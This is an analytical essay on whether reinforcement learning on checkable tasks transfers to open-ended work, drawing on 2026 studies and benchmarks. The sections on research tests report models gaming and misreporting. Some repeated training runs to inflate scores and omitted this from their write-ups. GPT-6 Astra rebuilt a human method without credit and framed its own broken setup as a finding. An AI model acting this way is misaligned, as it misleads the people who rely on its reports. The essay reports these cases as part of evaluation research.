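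Human professionals also get very few attempts. Nobody has run 1,560 companies, and an experienced campaign manager has seen too few elections to measure a 5% advantage. People who do this work well must learn mainly by studying other people's cases, asking why something failed, and applying judgement they formed on different work, rather than by counting wins and losses. Premise 3 is strongest for tasks like these, because nobody can supply millions of real outcomes to train on. But a model that could also apply judgement from other work might need only a few outcomes.

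## Whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones

Premise 4 is that skills learned on verifiable tasks don't transfer far enough to open-ended ones. Whether a model could learn such open-ended work from only a few real outcomes depends on whether that premise is true.

In her 2025 essay, Toner wrote that the pace of AI progress would depend largely on where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how much the benefits of training on graded tasks would carry over to other work. She already saw some carryover. Researchers had found that adding code to the pretraining data improved models at other problems that need logic. Training on mathematics and code also seemed to have taught models to notice a mistake and go back, and to split a problem into parts, both useful in almost any work.

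Other evidence was ambiguous, because companies publish so little about their training. OpenAI's Deep Research worked well outside mathematics and code, but OpenAI had also trained it on browsing tasks, so its success could have come from new ways of grading as much as from transfer. Toner's best guess was that developers would learn to grade only a small proportion of the work people want from AI, but that skills would transfer well enough for perhaps hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples to cover each further field. She didn't know how broad a field could be. One set of examples might be enough for managing an online business, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

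### Varying the tasks and the reward separately

A model trained by RLVR usually differs from one trained by RLHF in both its prompts and its reward, so comparing the models can't show whether the prompts or the reward caused a difference in skill. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, with the same RL algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, academic questions with known answers, or everyday chat requests. The reward came either from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model that wasn't given the correct answer.

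| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts with an automatic check (Math-RLVR) | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat prompts with a reward model (Chat-RM) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are the open-ended tests here. The share of the open-ended gain that mathematics training achieved alone is

share = (Math-RLVR score − starting score) ÷ (Chat-RM score − starting score)

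The ratio is 45% on AlpacaEval (25.6 ÷ 56.9) and 71% on Arena-Hard (37.7 ÷ 52.9). Taken at face value, these figures count against premise 4, since the model had practised only competition problems.

Transfer from chat to mathematics was even stronger. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet chat training produced 93% of the gain that mathematics training did on MATH-500. Mathematics training did slightly better on the harder AIME problems, with 14.3% against 11.7%.

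The AlpacaEval scores for other combinations of prompts and reward help to explain this asymmetry:

| Prompts | Automatic check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Academic questions | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Everyday chat | No answer key | 61.2 |

An automatic check scores only the final answer, so tone, relevance and choice of detail never affect the reward. More data of the same kind doesn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 230,000 academic questions with an automatic check, scored only 30.3. A reward model can favour answers with better tone, relevance and detail, but good answers to a competition problem differ little in these ways, so switching to a reward model added only 4.4 points there.

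Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training helps with mathematics because a strong reward model also detects correct reasoning. Another possibility is that almost any RL brings out mathematics that Qwen models learned in pretraining, since one of them improved even under the random rewards described earlier.

### Learning to answer at all

The large gains from mathematics training depend partly on the starting model. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the model's answers ran until they hit the length limit before mathematics training, compared with 3.2% afterward. Any training that teaches a model to answer the question and stop will raise its score, even if its reasoning on open-ended tasks has not improved.

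Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger Qwen model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions:

| Starting model | Test | Start | After mathematics training | After chat training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
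| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

Mathematics training barely improved the Llama model on open-ended tasks. This case is more relevant to premise 4, because the models that developers hope to make into managers can already hold a conversation. However, the Llama model also gained only 3.2 points on MATH-500, so it had less new mathematical skill to transfer.

As with DeepSeek's scores on these tests, some of the gain from chat training may come from learning to write what judges score highly, which would make the share from mathematics look smaller than it is. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, with 21.9 on AlpacaEval for the chat-trained 4B model and 8.9 for the mathematics-trained one. The lead also remained after a correction for length and formatting. All the models were small and wrote single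 replies without extended reasoning, so the tests didn't measure longer open-ended work such as running a hotel.

The result most relevant to Toner's guess is that Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on AlpacaEval after training on 1,000 chat prompts with the reward model (34.8) than after training on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose to 46.4 with 3,000 chat prompts, though the larger sets also meant more training steps.

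### Several fields at once

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five fields in which developers can supply automatic rewards. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example answers, so it could already converse and follow instructions, and then ran RL on each field separately. The benefits of mathematics training varied widely:

| Test | Before RL | After RL on mathematics | After RL on the tested field |
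|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 38.4 | 40.1 | 59.5 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 50.3 | 59.1 |

Mathematics training helped more with science questions than science training did, perhaps because the science questions need more calculation than scientific knowledge. Mathematics training also produced 40% of the available gain in coding, but only 8% in instruction following and 3% in tool use. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common rather than on how much general intelligence they appear to need. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly finds strong transfer from mathematics, moderate transfer from science and almost none from logic puzzles.

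Training on any one of the other four fields alone did not improve tool use, because the attempts contained no tool calls or exchanges over several turns. But training on all five together raised the tool-use score to 60.7, slightly above the 59.1 from training on tool use alone. Skills from the other fields apparently became useful once the model had some practice at tool use, which again fits Toner's guess.

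Training in one field can also interfere with learning another. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), models trained on mathematics and then chat were 9.6 points worse at chat than models trained on chat alone. Reversing the order lowered mathematics scores by only 1.3 points. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B did worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following when trained on four fields jointly than when trained on each separately, with a smaller gap in code. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference, but it did not include chat among its RL fields.

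Training order also mattered in Yin and colleagues' experiments, though less consistently. Compared with training on chat alone, training on mathematics and then chat slightly raised their 4B model's Arena-Hard score, to 80.3, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 48.8. Interference of this size makes a general model harder to train, but not impossible, and developers can limit it by training specialist models and merging them.

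### From short tasks to long ones

Managers and research directors do work that lasts for months, so transfer from short tasks to long ones matters as much as transfer between subjects. The most encouraging evidence comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the result passed, or zero if the model broke something that already worked.

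The model improved on all six benchmarks it was tested on. On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building complete systems, it completed 5 of 20 projects, up from 1, although none of its training tasks were that large. A gain of four projects in one run could be chance, but the gains on the other benchmarks are less likely to be. On DeepSWE, where agents add new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%.

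Mehta and colleagues read attempts from before and after training to see what had changed. On DeepSWE, the untrained model's median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model built almost everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model worked through every requirement, based its tests on the instructions instead of its own code, and built independent checks when nobody had supplied any. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new technical knowledge.

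Such habits would help with a legal brief or a business plan. But each training task came with a precise list of requirements, while much of a manager's job is deciding what the requirements should be. All three authors work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They also cite their earlier study, in which training a model on office work, with no programming, raised its score on a coding benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%.

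Experiments with artificial problems show limits to this kind of transfer. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended skills from problems with two to five steps to problems with six to nine. Models that knew only one strategy then levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while a model that already knew two kept improving by choosing between them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on basic skills transfers only weakly to harder tasks that need an unfamiliar operation. Transfer to the same formal problems written in realistic language was also weak, which is discouraging for open-ended work, where problems are rarely stated formally.

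### The pass@k test

How far skills can transfer depends partly on whether RL teaches new ones or only brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance on every problem in a set. After RL, it has a 50% chance on three fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest:

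| Attempts (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

RL looks like a large improvement when models get one attempt at each problem, but when they get 256, the model before RL solves more problems. This means RL has made the model more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports curves of this shape in real models. It compares starting models of up to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

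Yue and colleagues ruled out lucky guesses by reading the working on the hardest school-level problems that the starting model had answered correctly. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25. They concluded that RL had only made existing lines of reasoning more likely, and that the starting model limited which problems the trained model could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did let it solve new ones.

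One likely reason is that GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all fail. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems are the ones most in need of new reasoning. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated in problems the starting model could solve only occasionally.

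### Evidence that RL can build new skills

One reply is that these training runs were too short or included too few attempts per problem. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes two methods designed to fix this. ProRL continues training for thousands of steps, and BroRL samples more answers to each problem so that rare successes turn up. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could do on letter puzzles that it had handled poorly before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports training a model in stages until it fully solved a family of artificial problems designed for the study to require new strategies.

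In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch so they could see exactly what RL added. The model first learned to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". RL then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest of five levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem before RL, but could solve such problems within 16 attempts afterwards. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems.

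The harder levels used the same rules, but their step-by-step solutions didn't fit into 256 tokens. With a higher token limit, the starting model might have solved some of them slowly. But a reliable shortcut that a model was never shown is still a new skill in the ordinary sense, and much human expertise consists of combining steps in this way. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

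Agents that use tools may gain even more from RL. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that the RL-trained agent's lead over its starting model grew as k increased, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. The lead grew on tasks that required combining several interactions in ways the starting model could not.

### The latest findings

Work from autumn 2026 mostly supports Yue and colleagues on mathematics and science, and describes more precisely what RL does there. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics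 problems that only the RL-trained models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them. For ProRL v2, which had a long training run, the entire gain in physics at its usual token limit came from finishing in time.

These starting models had already learned to reason at length, often by imitating stronger models, so RL may have had less to add. The largest had 32 billion parameters.

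In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems before and after RL. RL raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts both versions solved about 61%. To find which changes mattered, they let the base model write its own answers and substituted the RL-trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its RL-trained version.

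RL also taught the model to choose the right word at the right moment. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to write it according to a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the RL-trained model could alone, so some of what RL taught was more useful than that model's own pass@k score suggested.

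Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL teaches new skills or amplifies existing ones depends on what the starting model can do. In experiments with small models, some could reliably do every part of a task but didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. RL worked once these models were given a modest number of examples of how to combine the parts. This fits the letter-rewriting experiment, where most training problems were short enough for the model to solve with steps it had already learned.

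### What each answer implies for premise 4

If RL mainly brings out existing skills, mathematics training can improve a model's legal or business judgement only as far as pretraining has already supplied that judgement. This supports premise 4 but makes premise 3 less important. Pretraining data contains an enormous amount of writing about law and management, and the run with 1,000 chat prompts suggests that bringing out a skill takes much less reward than building one. The argument then depends mostly on premise 5, especially on how much competence larger pretraining runs can add.

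If RL can build new skills, pretraining no longer sets the limit, but that alone doesn't refute premise 4. The model in the letter-rewriting experiment developed new shortcuts for the kind of problem it was rewarded for solving. Nobody has shown that new procedures learned in mathematics make a model better at choosing a research direction.

The pass@k test also understates what RL contributes to open-ended work. A program can pick out one correct proof among 256 attempts, but one excellent business plan among 256 is much less useful if nobody can tell which it is. A model that usually writes a good plan on its first attempt is therefore far more useful than the model it was trained from, even if that model could have written the same plan once in a hundred tries.

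Premise 4 is well supported as a claim about training on mathematics and code alone, for models that can already converse. It is weaker support for the conclusion that today's methods will fall short of AGI, because developers don't have to rely on transfer alone. In both chat and tool use, a modest amount of direct practice achieved much of what training on other tasks could not. It is unknown whether the same holds for work that takes months, since the longest tasks in these experiments lasted hours and came with written requirements.

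## How today's models perform on checkable and open-ended work

If the premises about reward and transfer are right, models should excel at work that a program can check and remain much weaker at everything else. Results from late 2026 broadly fit that pattern. But models are also improving quickly at open-ended work, and some of their weaknesses are not where the premises predict.

### Mathematics with a checker

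FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Its research-level problems each have a definite answer that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% at its launch in September 2026, as Latent Space reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The program checks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks even if its reasoning has gaps.

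On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and a program checked every step. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

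*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records four checks. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, Lean's kernel (the small core program that accepts or rejects each step) accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. Human readers still had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified that it does.

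These checks show that the proof is correct but don't explain it, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Rubinstein's working draft of a 265-page guide to the proof reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. No program could have graded the proof on how illuminating it is.

People also steered the work. Alpöge chose the problem, began with a simpler case and later moved to a setting that seemed to let him combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted these months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are therefore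 better evidence of what a model can do without an expert choosing its next step.

### Whether finding new ideas is open-ended work

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

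Finding such an idea looks like open-ended work, because there was no answer key for intermediate choices such as which structure to study or when to abandon an approach. But a proof is either correct or not, and rewarding a model only for correct proofs should also push it to learn which approaches are promising. *Reward is enough* proposes this mechanism.

It is uncertain how much of the judgement came from RL, because these models had also read a vast amount of mathematics in pretraining and companies publish too little about their training to separate the two effects. The results do show that systems trained by today's methods can do more than repeat known techniques. They also show that "verifiable" and "open-ended" are poor labels for whole tasks, because a task with a checkable result can still require open-ended work to reach it.

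But in each case people had stated the problem long before, and everyone knew what a solution would look like. A research director has to decide which problem deserves two years of work, and a mathematician sometimes has to decide whether a new definition is worth making. No proof checker scores those decisions. Skill at solving a given problem may help with choosing which problems to work on, but these results don't show whether it does.

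### Research projects with and without a score

AI research offers a more direct test, because it includes both measurable improvements and judgements about what to try. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a new technique for training language models after pretraining. The standard for comparison was the self-distillation method by Hübotter and colleagues described earlier, a recent human invention that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

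On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores follow the same bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

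Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper they were supposed to rediscover. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments produced poor results. None of the models matched the original result, so the difficulty lay in both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

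InnovationEval is weaker support for premise 3 than it first appears, because the task has an automatic score. Developers could train on tasks like this, but the attempts take a lot of compute. Giving 3,000 GPU-hours to each of 5.3 million attempts, the number in DeepSeek's first RL run, would occupy a million GPUs for almost two years. The obstacle is the availability of reward, and the repeated runs show that its robustness would also be a problem.

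In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on projects with no such score. They ran "shadow evaluations", in which agents try to answer the research questions of a finished but unpublished paper and its authors judge the results. These authors have often spent months on the same questions, and the agents can't have seen the answers. Kirgis and colleagues rejected blind peer review as a measure because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

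The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and access to models. The researchers who wrote the two original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The research team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the experts, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both left more than half of the budget for model access unspent.

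The agents' own AI reviews had raised many of the objections that the experts made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments. In these cases, AI could recognise many faults in a research paper that it could not yet avoid. A judge can supply useful reward under that condition, so it may still be possible to train AI on such work.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share it. The collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions. Better supporting software might help agents avoid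 getting stuck without changing the model.

Larger tests of this kind will probably need automatic graders. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents the paper, code and data behind each of 15 open scientific problems. A grading agent then answers narrow questions about each submission using two rubrics. One covers what the scientist would count as success, and the other covers conduct that would make the submission untrustworthy whatever its results. Repeating an experiment until it happens to give a good result would probably count as such conduct.

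### Work for employers and clients

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The graders judged the work as they would an employee's, so a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

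In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The same kind of model could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This agrees with the shadow evaluations, where the agents' proposals were better than their decisions about the evidence. In these two studies, the models were worse at noticing when a result was meaningless than at choosing a direction, although the argument from reward would suggest that choosing a direction should be their weakest point.

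A month later, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score. For example, if five tasks averaged 65% and a sixth scored 100%, the average for all six would be 71%.

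The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. People compare each AI result with the work that a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% (6 projects) when the index appeared, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8% (38 projects), with improved supporting software.

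This is probably the best evidence about open-ended work, because people judge the models' output against work a client paid for. Models still fail at most such projects, but their success rate rose more than sixfold.

GDPx, which the research company SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers more specialised professional work. Its 206 tasks come from 14 data companies and span 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. This weakness is hard to explain by reward signals alone, since software is one of the easiest fields to grade. GDPx can't represent professional work as a whole, because its designers chose the fields where they expected frontier models to matter most and left out others, such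 as government and real estate.

#### Writing and business

Writing matters in practice because open-ended requests, such as advice, explanation and creative writing, make up 56.4% of language model use, according to a figure cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The human comparisons in that study, described earlier, did not include stories by professional writers.

In the same experiment, the gap between the models depended on the test. On FictionBench, where a judge compares stories in pairs, the model trained with staged criteria finished 129 Elo rating points ahead of the one trained with a fixed rubric, which implies winning about 68% of direct comparisons. On a second benchmark, which gives each story a score, the two models were almost level, at 80.9 and 80.3.

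Evidence about how well models run businesses is mostly anecdotal. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other challenges, and called the model "jagged AGI". One such attempt can show that a model can build a product and a website, but not whether its commercial judgement is good, because one firm's profit depends too much on luck. Simulated businesses would allow more attempts, but they share the weakness of simulated markets described earlier.

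### Other explanations for the gap

Lack of consistent reward could produce this pattern, but so could several other things.

**Investment.** Developers have spent heavily on mathematics and code, partly because code sells, as Toner observed. A field that received little training would lag even if good reward signals were available. Computer use fits this explanation, since scores rose quickly as developers bought more practice environments. But the effects of investment and reward are hard to separate, because companies invest where training works.

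Few companies publish records of how they chose between projects or why a client rejected a design, so pretraining data contains little of this information. Epoch tried to compensate by giving Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's visual style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart. In InnovationEval, models that had probably seen the human method also failed to match it. Missing knowledge can therefore explain only part of the difficulty.

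Much of the Remote Labor Index consists of three-dimensional models, drawings and video. An AI model that can't detect that two walls fail to meet will do badly at architecture, however good its judgement. The low automation rate therefore reflects both weak perception and weak open-ended skill. Poor vision explains much less of the failure in AI research, where most of the material is text and numbers.

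**Length.** A client may reject a project for one serious fault, so small failures accumulate on long projects as they do over the checkpoints of OSWorld 2.0. If a model meets each of n requirements independently with probability q, it meets them all with probability qⁿ:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Meets all of 10 | Meets all of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
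| 99% | 90% | 61% |

At 95%, the model looks competent on short work but succeeds on only 8% of the long projects. At 99%, it would succeed on 61% of them. This could explain, without any difference in reward, why automation rates are low but rising quickly.

The Riemann proof was far longer than any freelance project, so length alone can't explain the contrast with mathematics. Lean could reject a faulty step in the proof as soon as Claude wrote it, so errors did not have to accumulate, whereas the freelance agent has no equivalent checker. A checker supplies reward during training and also catches mistakes during the work itself, so the gap between checkable and open-ended work would partly remain even if training had been equally good on both.

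A mathematics score counts correct answers, while the automation rate counts only work as good as a professional's, so a model could be equally far from the best human in both fields and get very different numbers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR, reports that measurement is also becoming harder within AI research. Tests can hide further progress once they become too easy, and can exaggerate the gap if only the hardest open-ended tasks remain.

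Performance is also uneven among fields with good automatic checks. Epoch combines benchmarks into separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Developers' training choices can evidently create gaps even where the reward is good.

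These explanations account for much of the difference, particularly in visual and long projects, but not all of it. Hong and colleagues found the same division among a single organisation's tasks, under one grading standard. The failures there and in the shadow evaluations were often plain errors of judgement. Weak reward for judgement is a reasonable explanation of those errors, though neither study tested it.

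### Whether the gap is closing

A low score does not mean slow progress. The Remote Labor Index and FrontierMath Tier 4 both started near zero, so their growth can be compared using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 97.6% | About 770 |
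| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | About 7 |

By this measure, mathematics improved much faster, and the gap between the two scores widened from 2.5 percentage points to 82. *Rubric Curriculum RL* also reports that the gap between open-ended and checkable fields had grown, though it was published before the autumn's models came out. The comparison in the table is rough because the periods differ and the freelance figure is for Fable 5, which Anthropic has since followed with 5.1 and 5.2. Scores also tend to rise more slowly for the same improvement in skill when a test's tasks vary widely in difficulty.

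The gap between these two scores will almost certainly shrink, because the mathematics score cannot rise any further. That will not show that open-ended skill is catching up. The Riemann proof suggests that mathematical ability kept growing after the benchmark could no longer measure it, so the difference in ability could still widen.

The evidence therefore suggests that the gap between checkable and open-ended work is large and widened up to mid-2026, though performance on both improved rapidly. The improvement on open-ended work counts against the strong conclusion, which requires progress there to stall. In an informal trial the previous February, models failed every task that Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave them from his own job. By October, Epoch had handed part of one routine task to a model. Owen and Bye also describe progress in AI research as exceptionally fast, despite poor results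 in their own test.

The growth could still slow down. Hong and colleagues warn that a model may get 65% by meeting the easier items on a rubric, while the remaining 35% may require most of the judgement. If models are mainly improving at the checkable parts of open-ended projects, scores will level off once those parts are done. Separate scores for the items that need judgement could show whether this is happening, which an average score can't.

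How much the remaining weakness matters depends on how much of a project it holds up. AI as Normal Technology applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

If AI did 80% of a research project a hundred times as fast and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only 4.8 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the remaining 20%, the project would finish 9.3 times as fast. A modest improvement in judgement could then speed up the project more than any further improvement in the parts that a program can already check.

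## Whether more computing power can make up for weak reward

Premise 5 holds that more computing power under the present recipe does not make up for missing reward and limited transfer. Developers can scale four things:

- Pretraining, with a larger model or more text.
- RL, with more attempts or longer ones.
- Thinking time, meaning the number of reasoning tokens a finished model writes before it answers.
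- Training environments, meaning distinct tasks with some way to score them.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) treats the first three as separate ways to improve a model. A company pays for training once but pays for thinking time on every question. Building environments takes human labour as well as computing power. For example, Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data to improve the model's reasoning about health.

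### How much one result can teach

Information theory limits what a model can learn from a single pass or fail. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, one result carries on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result that was nearly certain in advance tells the model much less:

| Attempts that succeed | Most information per result |
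|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits |

A model that fails after a million tokens gets the same single score as one that fails after a hundred. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 16.6 bits of information, although most carry less because they are partly predictable.

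A small amount of reward information can be enough if it is well targeted. The 5.3 million marks in DeepSeek's first RL run contained at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.66 megabytes, about as much as the plain text of one long novel. Training on them raised the model's AIME score about fivefold. Pretraining had already given the model many ways to approach a problem, and choosing one approach out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits if the results are reliable.

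Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs of this kind of selection. They compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after RL on mathematics, collecting 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three strategies, and the trained model used one of them every time. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 tries.

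Finer scoring carries more information. Ten independent rubric criteria, each met half the time, carry 10 bits if the model receives each result separately, but only about 2.7 bits if a program adds them into a total with equal weights. Self-distillation gives still finer feedback, with a separate signal for every token.

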